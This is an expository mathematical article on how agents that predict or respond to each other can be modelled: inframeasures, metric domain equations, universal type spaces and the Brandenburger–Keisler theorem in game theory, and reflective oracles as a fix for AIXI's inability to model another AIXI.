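An agent that does not know enough to settle on a single probability distribution can keep a set of them and judge each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set. Similar sets arise for programs that make some choices at random and others in an unspecified way. Keimel and Plotkin (2017) develop powerdomains for this combination.

Suppose an opponent plays 1 with a probability in [0.3, 0.8]. A bet that pays 1 if the opponent plays 1 has a worst-case value of 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 if the opponent plays 0 has a worst-case value of 0.2. Half of each bet pays 0.5 whatever the opponent plays, more than the 0.25 average of the two worst cases. The worst-case value ψ(f) of a payoff function f is therefore concave, whereas an ordinary expected value is linear.

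Inframeasures generalize such sets. They come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses need not include a complete description of the true environment. An inframeasure is a set whose members each combine a measure, whose total mass need not be 1, with a guaranteed payoff. An agent needs these extra features to update on evidence. One can also describe an inframeasure by its worst-case values alone, as a function ψ of the payoff function f. This ψ is monotone, concave and Lipschitz (ψ(f) changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in f), and ψ(0) is at least 0.

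A smaller set of probability distributions carries more information, and the least informative set contains every distribution. This order keeps the least upper bounds that V destroys. In the copier example, each of the two facts we learned corresponds to a set of distributions, and the intersection of these sets combines the facts. It contains both competing valuations, so we do not have to choose between them.

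Scott's method also works for inframeasures. An ω-BC domain is a continuous dcpo with a bottom element in which countably many points are enough to approximate all the others. Every set of points in it that has an upper bound must also have a least upper bound. These domains include {⊥, 0, 1} and the interval domain, and they are closed under function spaces. If D is an ω-BC domain, so is the space of inframeasures on D with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The equation for D therefore has a least solution among ω-BC domains when this space replaces V(D). The same is true for several narrower kinds of inframeasure, including those that correspond to sets of ordinary probability distributions.

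The proof starts with the space of all Scott-continuous functions from payoff functions to numbers, which is an ω-BC domain. A subset of this space is also an ω-BC domain if it contains the limits of its directed sets and the greatest lower bounds of its non-empty subsets. Both operations preserve concavity, but taking lower bounds does not preserve linearity, because the lower of two expected values is usually not the expected value under any single distribution. The argument therefore does not work for ordinary probability. The Lipschitz constant has to stay below a fixed number because the greatest lower bound of infinitely many increasingly steep functions can be discontinuous.

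Scott continuity also requires worst-case values to respect limits, but only when the payoff functions increase as n grows. In that case, the worst-case values converge to the worst-case value of the limit. This can fail for other sequences. Let the set contain every probability distribution on [0, 1], and let fₙ be 1 everywhere except for a V-shaped dip to 0 that narrows and moves toward the left endpoint as n grows. Each point is eventually outside the dip, so the functions converge to the constant 1, which has worst-case value 1, even though every fₙ has worst-case value 0.

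An agent that judges its options by their worst cases can value them even when its opponent gives no definite answer, but its choice between them may not be a permitted policy. Suppose it can either decline or bet that its opponent will play 1, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. If it knows only that the probability of the opponent playing 1 is in [0, 1], the bet could lose 1 on average, so it declines. If it learns that the probability is in [0.9, 1], the bet gains at least 0.8 on average, so it accepts. More information has replaced one definite action with another, so the policy is not monotone and no agent in D has it.

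### Equations in metric spaces

America and Rutten (1989), in *Solving Reflexive Domain Equations in a Category of Complete Metric Spaces*, solve equations using distances between points instead of an order and partial answers. The distances are never more than 1, and the spaces are complete, meaning that every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close together has a limit. America and Rutten wanted spaces of concurrent processes in which two processes are closer the longer it takes for their behavior to differ.

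America and Rutten model their method on Banach's fixed-point theorem. If a map from a complete metric space to itself multiplies every distance by at most some c < 1, applying it repeatedly from any starting point converges to its only fixed point. They prove the corresponding result for equations X ≅ F(X), where F builds one space from another. They calculate a coefficient for F from the way it is built, and if the coefficient is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, up to a distance-preserving isomorphism.

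To apply this to agents, let X be a space in which each agent is a policy f from X to [0, 1] that satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ½ d(x, y)

and let each such policy belong to exactly one agent. These are the policies with Lipschitz constant at most ½. The distance between two agents is the largest difference between their answers to any opponent, or the least upper bound of these differences if there is no largest one.

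A policy has Lipschitz constant ½ if it does not increase distances after we halve all the distances in X. Under America and Rutten's rules, halving has coefficient ½ and the fixed space [0, 1] has coefficient 0. The coefficient of a space of maps that do not increase distances is the sum of the coefficients of its domain and codomain, here ½ + 0 = ½. Because this is less than 1, the equation has a unique solution.

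We can build the space of agents in stages, using a metric version of the embeddings and projections in Scott's method. The first stage, X₀, has one agent, and each later stage, Xₙ₊₁, consists of the ½-Lipschitz policies from Xₙ to [0, 1].

| Stage | Agents | Largest error in approximating the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ | One agent, placed at probability 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ | Unconditional agents, one for each probability | 1/4 |
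| X₂ | ½-Lipschitz policies toward the agents in X₁ | at most 1/8 |

For example, X₁ approximates a policy g in X₂ by the constant g(1/2). Every point of [0, 1] is within 1/2 of 1/2, so the error is at most 1/4. The error at least halves at each stage, so the errors from stage n onward add up to at most 1/2ⁿ. Every agent in X is therefore within 0.001 of an agent from stage 10. Each approximation here is a complete agent whose probabilities are slightly wrong, whereas an approximation in Scott's construction leaves some answers blank.

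The solution is unique for the same reason. If there were two solutions, the construction would embed one in the other with some error δ. Applying F leaves the embedding unchanged, because both spaces solve the equation, but multiplies the error by at most ½. So δ ≤ δ/2, which means δ = 0. By contrast, the value of ω(ω) in Scott's model depends on how one connects the two lowest levels.

For any two agents a and b in X, the answer a(b) is an exact probability. A program can estimate it to any precision, given good enough approximations of a and b. For instance, replacing b with its stage-9 approximation changes the answer by less than 0.001.

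X is also compact, which means that for any positive distance, there is a finite list of agents such that every agent is within that distance of one on the list. This is because each stage is compact and the stages come arbitrarily close to all of X. Ordinary probability distributions on X are therefore well behaved, and an agent that is unsure about its opponent can average its answers. *Solutions of Functorial and Non-Functorial Metric Domain Equations* (Alessi, Baldan and colleagues, 1995) studies equations of this kind in compact metric spaces as well as complete ones, and shows that certain classes of them have unique solutions.

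### Which responses fit

No agent in X follows the contrarian policy. The agents "always 0" and "always 1" are at distance 1, so an agent's answers to them can differ by at most ½, but the contrarian would have to answer 1 to the first and 0 to the second. This limit on how quickly answers can change excludes the contrarian, although including it would cause no contradiction.

Now take any policy of the form h(x(x)), which responds to what the observed agent would do on observing itself. For two agents x and y,

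|x(x) − y(y)| ≤ |x(x) − x(y)| + |x(y) − y(y)| ≤ ½ d(x, y) + d(x, y)

The ½ appears because x is a ½-Lipschitz policy, and the other term appears because x and y differ by at most d(x, y) on any opponent. The map from x to x(x) therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 1.5. If h has Lipschitz constant L, the policy has constant at most 1.5L. This is at most ½ when L ≤ 1/3, which guarantees that the policy has an agent.

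No larger L works. Let z be the agent "always 0", and for each number c from 0 to 2/3, let x_c be the agent that answers any agent y with c + y(z)/2, capped at 1. Then x_c(z) = c, so x_c(x_c) = 1.5c. The agents x_c and x_c′ are |c − c′| apart, but their answers to themselves differ by 1.5|c − c′|. These answers cover [0, 1], so if h is steeper than 1/3 between any two probabilities, the policy h(x(x)) is too steep for X.

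A contrarian must therefore be very noisy to be in X. An agent that does the opposite one third of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin has the response 2/3 − p/3, which is just flat enough, and it plays 1 with probability 1/2 when it observes itself. In the interval domain, 1% noise was enough to produce this answer. The response 1 − p/2, which gave the exact answer 2/3 in the interval domain, is too steep for any agent in X.

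Oesterheld's program, which cooperates outright with probability ε, belongs to X only if ε is at least ½. With ε = ½ it is certain to cooperate with a copy of itself, but it also cooperates half the time with an unconditional defector. Cooperating with it can still pay more than defecting. In the previous section's game of taking $1 or giving $3, an opponent gets $2.50 on average against this program by always taking the dollar, and $3 by always giving.

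The main drawback is that agents are limited in how differently they can treat different opponents. Since no two agents are more than 1 apart, an agent's probability of cooperating can vary by at most ½ over all its opponents. So no agent in X can be certain to cooperate with unconditional cooperators and certain to defect against unconditional defectors, even though this policy involves no self-reference.

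Raising the Lipschitz bound from ½ to any c below 1 helps only a little. The equation still has a unique solution, but probabilities can vary by at most c, and an agent for h(x(x)) exists only if h has a Lipschitz constant of at most c/(1 + c), which is always less than ½. At c = 1 the coefficient reaches 1 and the theorem no longer applies. If all continuous policies are allowed, as Garrabrant's question requires, the coefficient is infinite, and America and Rutten leave such equations open.

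## Beliefs about beliefs in game theory, 1967 to 2012

The spaces built so far describe what agents do when they observe each other. Game theorists encountered the same regress when they studied players' beliefs. A player's best move depends on what the other players will do, which depends on their beliefs, including their beliefs about the first player. If players are also unsure about the rules or the payoffs, each has an infinite hierarchy of beliefs: beliefs about those facts, beliefs about the other players' beliefs about those facts, and so on.

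In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to avoid writing out the hierarchy. Harsanyi gave each player a set of types, and gave each type a single probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other players' types. Suppose Ann and Bob are unsure whether tomorrow will be wet or dry. Bob has seen a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Ann knows this but has not seen the forecast, and thinks wet and dry equally likely. Bob has type b₁ if the forecast was wet and type b₂ if it was dry. Ann has one type, a, with these beliefs:

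| | Bob has type b₁ | Bob has type b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Bob's type b₁ assigns probability 0.8 to wet weather, and his type b₂ assigns it 0.2. Both types are certain that Ann has type a. These few numbers determine beliefs of every order. For example, Ann is certain that Bob is certain that she assigns probability 0.5 to wet weather. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, considers this compactness the strength of Harsanyi's method.

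The example leaves out many possible beliefs. For instance, neither of Bob's types suspects that Ann has secretly seen the forecast. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, explain that a type space may lack types that a larger one contains. A universal type space would solve this problem, because every other type space would map into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs.

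### The universal type space

In *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, Mertens and Zamir (1985) built such a space from the hierarchies themselves. Let S be {wet, dry}, and let Δ(Z) be the set of probability distributions over a space Z.

A first-order belief is a point of Δ(S). With two weather states this is just the probability of wet weather, a number in [0, 1]. A second-order belief is a point of

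Δ(S × [0, 1])

which is a distribution over pairs consisting of the weather and the other player's first-order belief. Ann's first-order belief in the example is 0.5. Her second-order belief is the table above with Bob's types replaced by their first-order beliefs:

| Weather | Bob's probability of wet | Ann's probability for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wet | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.1 |
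| Dry | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A third-order belief is a distribution over the weather and Bob's first two orders of belief, and so on.

An agent's beliefs of different orders must be consistent, a condition called coherence. Ann's second-order belief gives wet weather a total probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which matches her first-order belief. If her first-order belief were 0.7, the two beliefs would be incoherent. In general, if we take Ann's belief of order n + 1 and ignore the highest order of Bob's beliefs, we must get her belief of order n. The threads in Scott's D∞ satisfy a similar condition.

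The next step is to turn the infinite sequence into one distribution. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a simpler version of the construction in 1993, and *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Oyama, 2015) presents it for two agents. Their version uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem, by which a coherent sequence of distributions over longer and longer finite lists comes from exactly one distribution over infinite lists. A coherent hierarchy for Ann therefore amounts to a single distribution over the weather and Bob's whole hierarchy.

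But Ann might believe that Bob's hierarchy is incoherent, and then it would not amount to a single distribution. The construction therefore keeps only hierarchies in which Ann is certain that Bob is coherent, certain that Bob is certain that she is coherent, and so on. The remaining hierarchies form a space T with

T ≅ Δ(S × T)

Each type is a distribution over the weather and the other player's type, and each such distribution belongs to exactly one type. The correspondence is continuous in both directions. Hellwig (2016) showed that this remains true under two other notions of closeness between hierarchies, which game theorists had introduced so that similar types behave similarly. Mertens and Zamir also proved that games with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game of this kind.

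This equation is easier to solve than Scott's because T does not appear on the left of an arrow. A map from one space to another carries distributions over the first to distributions over the second, so the stages can be connected without embedding-projection pairs. The probabilities are also exact, with no need for intervals or a bottom element.

### Why there is no diagonal contradiction

Lawvere's theorem applies to a map from T to a function space Y^T, but Δ(S × T) is not a function space. Ann's type assigns probabilities to sets of Bob's types, and the probabilities of disjoint sets must add. Nothing requires a type for every function on T or every subset of T. Both T and Δ(S × T) have as many points as the real line, while the collection of all subsets of T is larger.

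We can still try to build a contradiction. Ann and Bob face the same construction, so we can use one space T for both. Each type in T assigns a probability to the other player having that same type. Let D be the set of types for which this probability is 0. D is an event to which types assign probabilities, so some type d is certain that the other player's type is in D.

If d were not in D, it would give positive probability to the other player having type d, a type outside D, and so would not be certain of D after all. So d is in D, and gives probability 0 to the other player having type d. This is consistent, because one can be certain of a set without giving positive probability to each of its members. For example, someone who picks a real number between 0 and 1 at random is certain to get a number in that range, though each number has probability 0.

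The contradiction would return if d had to give positive probability to every member of D and to nothing else, because d would then be in D exactly when it was not in D. No type can meet this condition, since a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many points and D is uncountable. For example, D contains every type other than c that is certain that the other player has type c. Ann can therefore be certain of the diagonal set, even though no type can give positive probability to each of its members.

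### Beliefs without topology, and knowledge

Mertens and Zamir assumed that S is a compact space, while Brandenburger and Dekel assumed that it is a complete metric space with a countable dense subset. Heifetz and Samet considered the case where S has no topology, only a collection of events that can have probabilities. A coherent hierarchy still assigns a probability to every event that involves finitely many orders of belief. Extending these probabilities to all events requires countable additivity, meaning that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. In a companion paper, Heifetz and Samet constructed a coherent hierarchy that has no such extension, so it describes beliefs at every finite order but is not a type.

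A universal type space still exists. Heifetz and Samet construct it from only the hierarchies that occur in some type space, rather than from all coherent hierarchies. Each of these has a countably additive distribution in the space where it occurs. Heifetz and Samet transfer that distribution to the new space and show that the result does not depend on which type space it came from. According to *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (2008), Martin Meier proved that this universal space is also complete, meaning that every possible belief over it belongs to some type.

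The program fails for knowledge. In a knowledge space, each player divides the states of the world into cells and knows only which cell contains the actual state. Heifetz and Samet prove in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (1998) that no universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two players and at least two states of nature.

They trace the difference to continuity. Suppose Bob has picked a whole number and Ann has no information about it. Ann does not know that the number is below n for any particular n, but she knows that it is below some n. Her knowledge about the finite bounds does not determine her knowledge about their limit. Probabilities behave differently because the probabilities that the number is below 10, 100, 1000 and so on must approach 1.

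Their proof uses two drinkers and a coin toss. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed, and a player who is sober at stage n + 1 knows whether the other was sober at stage n. Each player eventually gives in and stays drunk through all the remaining finite stages. From then on, a player learns nothing more about the other, and so cannot tell whether the other gave in for good at an odd or an even stage. A further stage, ω, follows all the finite ones, and a player who is sober at ω knows whether that stage was odd or even. Facts about finite orders of knowledge do not determine whether a player is sober at stage ω, so a full description must go beyond the finite orders.

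The same thing happens at every later limit stage. Heifetz and Samet define the rank of a knowledge space as the length of the longest description it needs, and construct spaces of every rank. A map that preserves knowledge never leads to a space of lower rank, so no single space can contain all the others.

Meier (2006), in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, found a universal space for probabilities that are finitely but not necessarily countably additive, provided that one limits which sets can have probabilities. If every subset must have a probability, there is again no universal space.

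### The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem

In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler found a contradiction that needs two players. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, define an assumption as a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all that player's other beliefs. They then consider this situation:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

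Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is correct, so she does not believe that it is wrong. If she does not, then the assumption she attributes to him is false, so she does believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

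The formal version replaces probabilities with possibilities. Ann and Bob each have a set of states. In each of her states, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible, and likewise for Bob. Let Y be a set of Bob's states.

- A state x of Ann *believes* Y if every state that x considers possible is in Y.
- A state x of Ann *assumes* Y if the states that x considers possible are exactly the members of Y.

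The definitions for Bob are the same with the players exchanged. Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that, in x, Ann considers possible only those states of Bob in which he rules out x. D is the formal counterpart of "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

Suppose that in some state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state y of Bob's that she considers possible, Bob considers possible exactly the members of D.

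1. If x₀ is in D, take any y that x₀ considers possible. Since y assumes D, it considers x₀ possible. But x₀ is in D, so y rules out x₀, which is a contradiction.
2. If x₀ is not in D, then x₀ considers possible some y that considers x₀ possible. Since y assumes D, everything y considers possible is in D, including x₀. This is also a contradiction.

So no such x₀ exists. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, for each non-empty set of one player's states that the language can define, the other player has a state that assumes it. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which has "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". If a model were complete, some of Bob's states would assume D, and x₀ would be a state of Ann's that assumes the set of those states.

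The argument must also show that D is not empty, because completeness does not cover empty sets. Brandenburger and Keisler do this with a short chain of simpler statements, starting with "Bob rules out nothing". Every model therefore has a gap at one of six specific statements. This result is much stronger than what a cardinality argument gives, since a language with countably many formulas defines only countably many sets, and an infinite model has enough states for players to assume them all. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if players can use the same logical tools as the theorist who models them, they can think of statements they cannot assume.

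The contradiction depends on requiring players to assume sets rather than just believe them. If each player need only believe every non-empty set of the other's states at some state, we can meet the requirement without contradiction by pairing Ann's states with Bob's and making each player certain, at each state, of the state paired with it. The contradiction also depends on requiring completeness for both players. If only Ann must be able to assume every non-empty set of Bob's states, we can give her one state for each such set, at which she assumes it.

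This explains why the theorem does not rule out the universal type space. Being certain of a set corresponds to believing it, and T contains a type for every consistent belief of this kind, including certainty about the diagonal set from the previous argument. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) also distinguishes the result from Moore's paradox, in which someone cannot sensibly believe "it is raining but I do not believe it". Moore's sentence is paradoxical only for people who are aware of their own beliefs, whereas the proof above uses only beliefs about the other player.

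### From two players to one

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, which Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper published in conference proceedings in 2012, reduces the two-player argument to Lawvere's. They combine the players' possibility relations into a single table whose rows and columns are both Ann's states. The entry R(x, x′) is 1 if Ann in state x considers possible some state of Bob in which he considers x′ possible, and 0 otherwise.

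Let p be any property of Ann's states, and suppose x₀ believes that Bob assumes p. Every state of Bob that x₀ considers possible then considers possible exactly the states with property p, so

R(x₀, x′) = p(x′)

for every x′. Row x₀ of the table is p. If every property has such an x₀, every property appears as a row, and Lawvere's theorem applies. The set D is the flipped diagonal, 1 − R(x, x), and the impossible state of Ann is the contrarian. The reduction needs x₀ to consider at least one state of Bob possible. Otherwise x₀ would believe everything, for lack of a counterexample, and its row would contain only zeros.

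The table also explains the sentence's pattern. The ability to represent every property passes backward along a chain of beliefs, so one can add more players, as in "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes p." Any number of beliefs followed by one assumption gives the same result. Abramsky and Zvesper also prove a converse, that a link in the chain must be belief to pass this ability on.

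As in Lawvere's theorem, only operations without a fixed point cause a contradiction. If the language has no negation, all its operations on truth values preserve order, so they have fixed points by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Brandenburger and Keisler had already built models that are complete for such a language. In these models, players can assume every non-empty compact set of the other player's states. The set D is not compact but its complement is, so Bob can assume that Ann is outside D but not that she is in it.

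Abramsky and Zvesper obtain models of this kind by solving a pair of equations:

T_a ≅ P(S_b × T_b) and T_b ≅ P(S_a × T_a)

Here S_a and S_b are the players' sets of strategies, T_a and T_b are their sets of types, and P(X) is the collection of permitted subsets of X. In a solution, exactly one type assumes each permitted set. They start with a single point and apply the equations repeatedly, as in the construction of D∞. The number of steps depends on the subsets:

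| Setting | Permitted subsets | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sets | Finite subsets | Two infinite runs of steps, one after the other |
| Stone spaces (compact spaces such as the set of infinite strings of 0s and 1s) | Closed subsets | One infinite run |
| Algebraic lattices (a class of Scott's ordered spaces) | Scott-closed subsets | One infinite run |

For plain sets, they can also allow infinite subsets below a certain enormous size. None of these solutions allows all subsets, because Cantor's theorem rules that out.

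### Types that must also act

A type describes a player's beliefs, so a theory of agents must also describe their choices. The usual method is to include the other player's strategy among the things a player is uncertain about. If X_a and X_b are Ann's and Bob's sets of strategies, Ann's types are distributions over X_b × T_b, and Bob's are distributions over X_a × T_a. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, calls a strategy rational at a type if it is a best response to that type's beliefs about the other player's strategy. One can then require that each player is rational, is certain that the other is rational, is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

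These conditions can leave the choice wide open. In Matching Pennies, let Ann be the player who wins if the coins match. Four types are enough to support every action:

| Type | Plays | Is certain that the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | Heads | has type b₁ and plays heads |
| Bob's b₁ | Heads | has type a₂ and plays tails |
| Ann's a₂ | Tails | has type b₂ and plays tails |
| Bob's b₂ | Tails | has type a₁ and plays heads |

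All four types are rational and are certain of each other's rationality at every order. If a₁ meets b₁, both play heads, so Ann is right about Bob and Bob is wrong about Ann. Every other pairing also leaves one player wrong, since each expects to win. Wolpert's two devices are arranged the same way, with one trying to agree and the other to differ. The arrangement causes no contradiction here because a type's beliefs do not have to be true, but this also means that an embedded agent relying on such beliefs could lose every time while being completely certain.

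In finite games, the strategies that meet these conditions are exactly the rationalizable ones, which survive when we repeatedly remove strategies that are never a best response. Zoble shows that in infinite games, whether this holds can depend on the axioms of set theory. Building the types requires choosing a supporting belief for every surviving strategy, and the choices must be measurable so that probabilities can be assigned. Under the continuum hypothesis, which can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms, some game has a rationalizable strategy that no suitable type supports.

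*Data as Commodity* (2025) calls the universal space the correct general answer but "useless for computation", because even second-order beliefs are distributions over a continuum. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, avoid this problem by fixing one finite game and keeping only the distinctions that affect best replies in it. They describe a type by a sequence of sets of actions. The first set contains all the player's actions, and each later set contains the best replies to beliefs about the other players' previous sets. The sets can only shrink, so for a player with k actions they change at most k − 1 times. Gossner and Veiel prove that a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, generates all the possible sequences. In Matching Pennies, every type has the same description, which permits both heads and tails.

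In a type space, an agent can always play a best response to its own beliefs, which is not always possible if policies must be continuous. The agent's rule for choosing actions only has to be regular enough for its outcomes to have probabilities, so it can change abruptly as beliefs change, as the best reply in Matching Pennies does.

The serious limitation appears when players can respond to each other's types, as programs do when they read each other's source code. Bob's strategy is then a function g from Ann's types to actions, and Ann's type must include beliefs about g. With two actions and all functions permitted, the equation becomes

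T ≅ Δ({0, 1}^T × T)

For every function g from T to {0, 1}, there must be a type that is certain that Bob follows g, and different functions need different types. T would then have at least as many points as there are functions from T to {0, 1}, which Cantor's theorem rules out. Allowing only continuous functions makes these policies useless, because every one of them is then constant. Mixing two beliefs in changing proportions turns one gradually into the other, so T is connected, and a continuous function from a connected space to {0, 1} takes only one value.

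Standard type spaces avoid the problem because the theorist fixes the set of strategies before constructing the types. A player's action can depend on that player's own type but not on the other player's. Agents that respond to each other need priors over each other's strategies, and those strategies may depend on such priors.

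## Reflective oracles, 2015 to 2025: predicting agents as powerful as oneself

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium. Each player must choose a best reply to its beliefs, and those beliefs must contain a grain of truth, meaning they give some weight to the other players' actual strategies. Because the other players are also choosing best replies to their beliefs, the players need a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. The computable environments that AIXI considers do not form such a class, because AIXI is not computable.

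### Why AIXI cannot model another AIXI

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting the next bit of a sequence. The hypotheses are all programs that output bits, and a program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length.

Suppose an environment contains a copy of this predictor and always outputs the bit that the copy considers less likely. If the hypotheses included a program for this environment, the predictor would become nearly certain of each next bit after enough observations. But it never assigns the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so the hypotheses can't include such a program. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, point out that one could also build such an environment around a real predictor.

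The predictor needs more power than its hypotheses because some programs never output a next bit. To avoid waiting for them forever, it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program halts. The oracle cannot report whether programs that call it halt, and the predictor is such a program. A stronger oracle could, but a predictor that used it would again be outside its own hypotheses.

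Even an oracle that only has to report a program's output if it halts, and can return an arbitrary bit if it doesn't, is impossible for programs that can call the oracle. A program that asks the oracle for its own output and returns the opposite always halts, so the oracle must report its output correctly, but any answer it gives is wrong.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that comes within a chosen ε of the best expected reward is. Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, argued that the same problem affects any ideal Bayesian agent that lives in one of the worlds it considers possible and knows everything that would happen in each of them. Game theory avoids the resulting contradiction by letting players randomize, and Fallenstein proposed oracles that randomize too.

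### The definition

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider machines that can toss coins and call an oracle O. A query (M, p) consists of a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself call O. The oracle always returns 0 or 1, and it is reflective if, for every machine M that halts with probability 1,

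- P(M outputs 1) > p implies that O(M, p) = 1
- P(M outputs 1) < p implies that O(M, p) = 0

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias. Repeated calls give independent answers.

The contrarian machine M calls O(M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r > 1/2, the oracle must answer 1, so r = 1 and 1 − r = 0, a contradiction.
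- If 1 − r < 1/2, the oracle must answer 0, so r = 0 and 1 − r = 1, again a contradiction.

The only possibility left is r = 1/2, and M outputs 1 with probability 1/2. Every reflective oracle gives this result. If M queries 0.4 instead of 1/2, the same argument shows that it outputs 1 with probability 0.4.

The definition also covers machines that may run forever. The second condition then becomes

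P(M outputs 0) > 1 − p implies that O(M, p) = 0

If a machine's value in the interval domain is [0.3, 0.8], the oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.8. Between these bounds, a reflective oracle like those Fallenstein and colleagues construct switches from 1 to 0 at a single threshold, which is the machine's completed probability. The oracle thus replaces each interval with an exact number inside it, which no continuous rule could do for every response.

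### Existence by Kakutani's theorem

Whether such an oracle exists is not obvious, because each answer may depend on infinitely many others. The contrarian alone shows how the proof works. If the oracle currently answers 1 with probability r, a corrected oracle should answer 1 if r < 1/2 and 0 if r > 1/2. An ordinary function that jumps from 1 to 0 at r = 1/2 may have no fixed point. But at r = 1/2 any answer is correct, so the correction is a set-valued map:

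F(r) = {1} if r < 1/2, [0, 1] if r = 1/2, and {0} if r > 1/2

The point 1/2 belongs to F(1/2), so it is a fixed point in the sense that matters here.

Kakutani's theorem says when a set-valued map F has a point x that belongs to F(x). Ky Fan extended it to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The theorem applies to a non-empty space that is compact and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), provided that

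- each set F(x) is non-empty, closed and convex
- F has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x)

In Fallenstein and colleagues' proof, a candidate oracle is a pair of functions, r and v. The value r(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and v(M) is the supposed probability that M outputs 1. All these values are in [0, 1], so the set of candidates is a product of countably many copies of [0, 1], which is compact and convex.

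F sends a candidate (r, v) to the set of all corrected candidates (r′, v′). The new answers r′ must agree with the old v, so r′(M, p) is 1 if v(M) > p, 0 if v(M) < p, and any number in [0, 1] if v(M) = p. v′ comes from running each machine for one step. Here, a machine's description includes the current contents of its tapes, so its next state counts as another machine.

| First step of M | v′(M) |
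|---|---|
| Goes to state N | v(N) |
| Tosses a fair coin and goes to N or N′ | The average of v(N) and v(N′) |
| Calls the oracle on (K, p) and goes to N on answer 1, N′ on answer 0 | r(K, p)·v(N) + (1 − r(K, p))·v(N′) |
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | Any number in [0, 1] |

Each coordinate of the corrected candidate is either a fixed number or free to be anything in [0, 1], so F(r, v) is non-empty, closed and convex. For v′, the closed graph property follows from taking limits on both sides of the rules. For r′, suppose v(M) > p in the limit. Then vₙ(M) > p for all large enough n, so r′ₙ(M, p) = 1 for those n and in the limit. The case v(M) < p works the same way, and if v(M) = p there is nothing to check. Cole Wyeth noted in a comment on Benya Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) that checking sequences is enough only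 in suitable spaces, which include countable products like this one.

By Kakutani's theorem, some candidate is one of its own corrections. Its v satisfies all the rules in the table at once. By induction on the number of steps, v(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. Letting n grow gives

P(M outputs 1) ≤ v(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0)

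so v(M) is a valid completed probability, and r is a reflective oracle.

The theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. For a finite set of n queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary method, provided that each machine involved calls the oracle at most B times and only on queries in the set. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria yield the oracle's answers. For the contrarian's single query, the game has three players.

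### How computable the oracles are

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to any precision. Then a machine T could estimate the probability that O(T, 1/2) = 1 to within 1/3, and output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T never tosses a coin or calls the oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. T therefore outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the requirement that the oracle answer correctly. A machine that reverses the oracle's answers causes no contradiction if it only receives random answers and cannot calculate their probabilities.

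The next best thing is a limit-computable oracle. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) showed that one exists. They list all queries and search for the answers in stages. A candidate at stage k assigns a multiple of 1/2ᵏ to each of the first k queries. A program can test it by running the machines in those queries for k steps and checking whether any answer is already wrong. If the candidate passes, the search looks for a refinement at stage k + 1, in which each old answer changes by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no refinement passes, the search backtracks.

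Each stage has only finitely many candidates, and rounding an actual reflective oracle gives a path that never fails. The search therefore revises each stage only a finite number of times, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle. But nobody running the search can tell when an answer is final.

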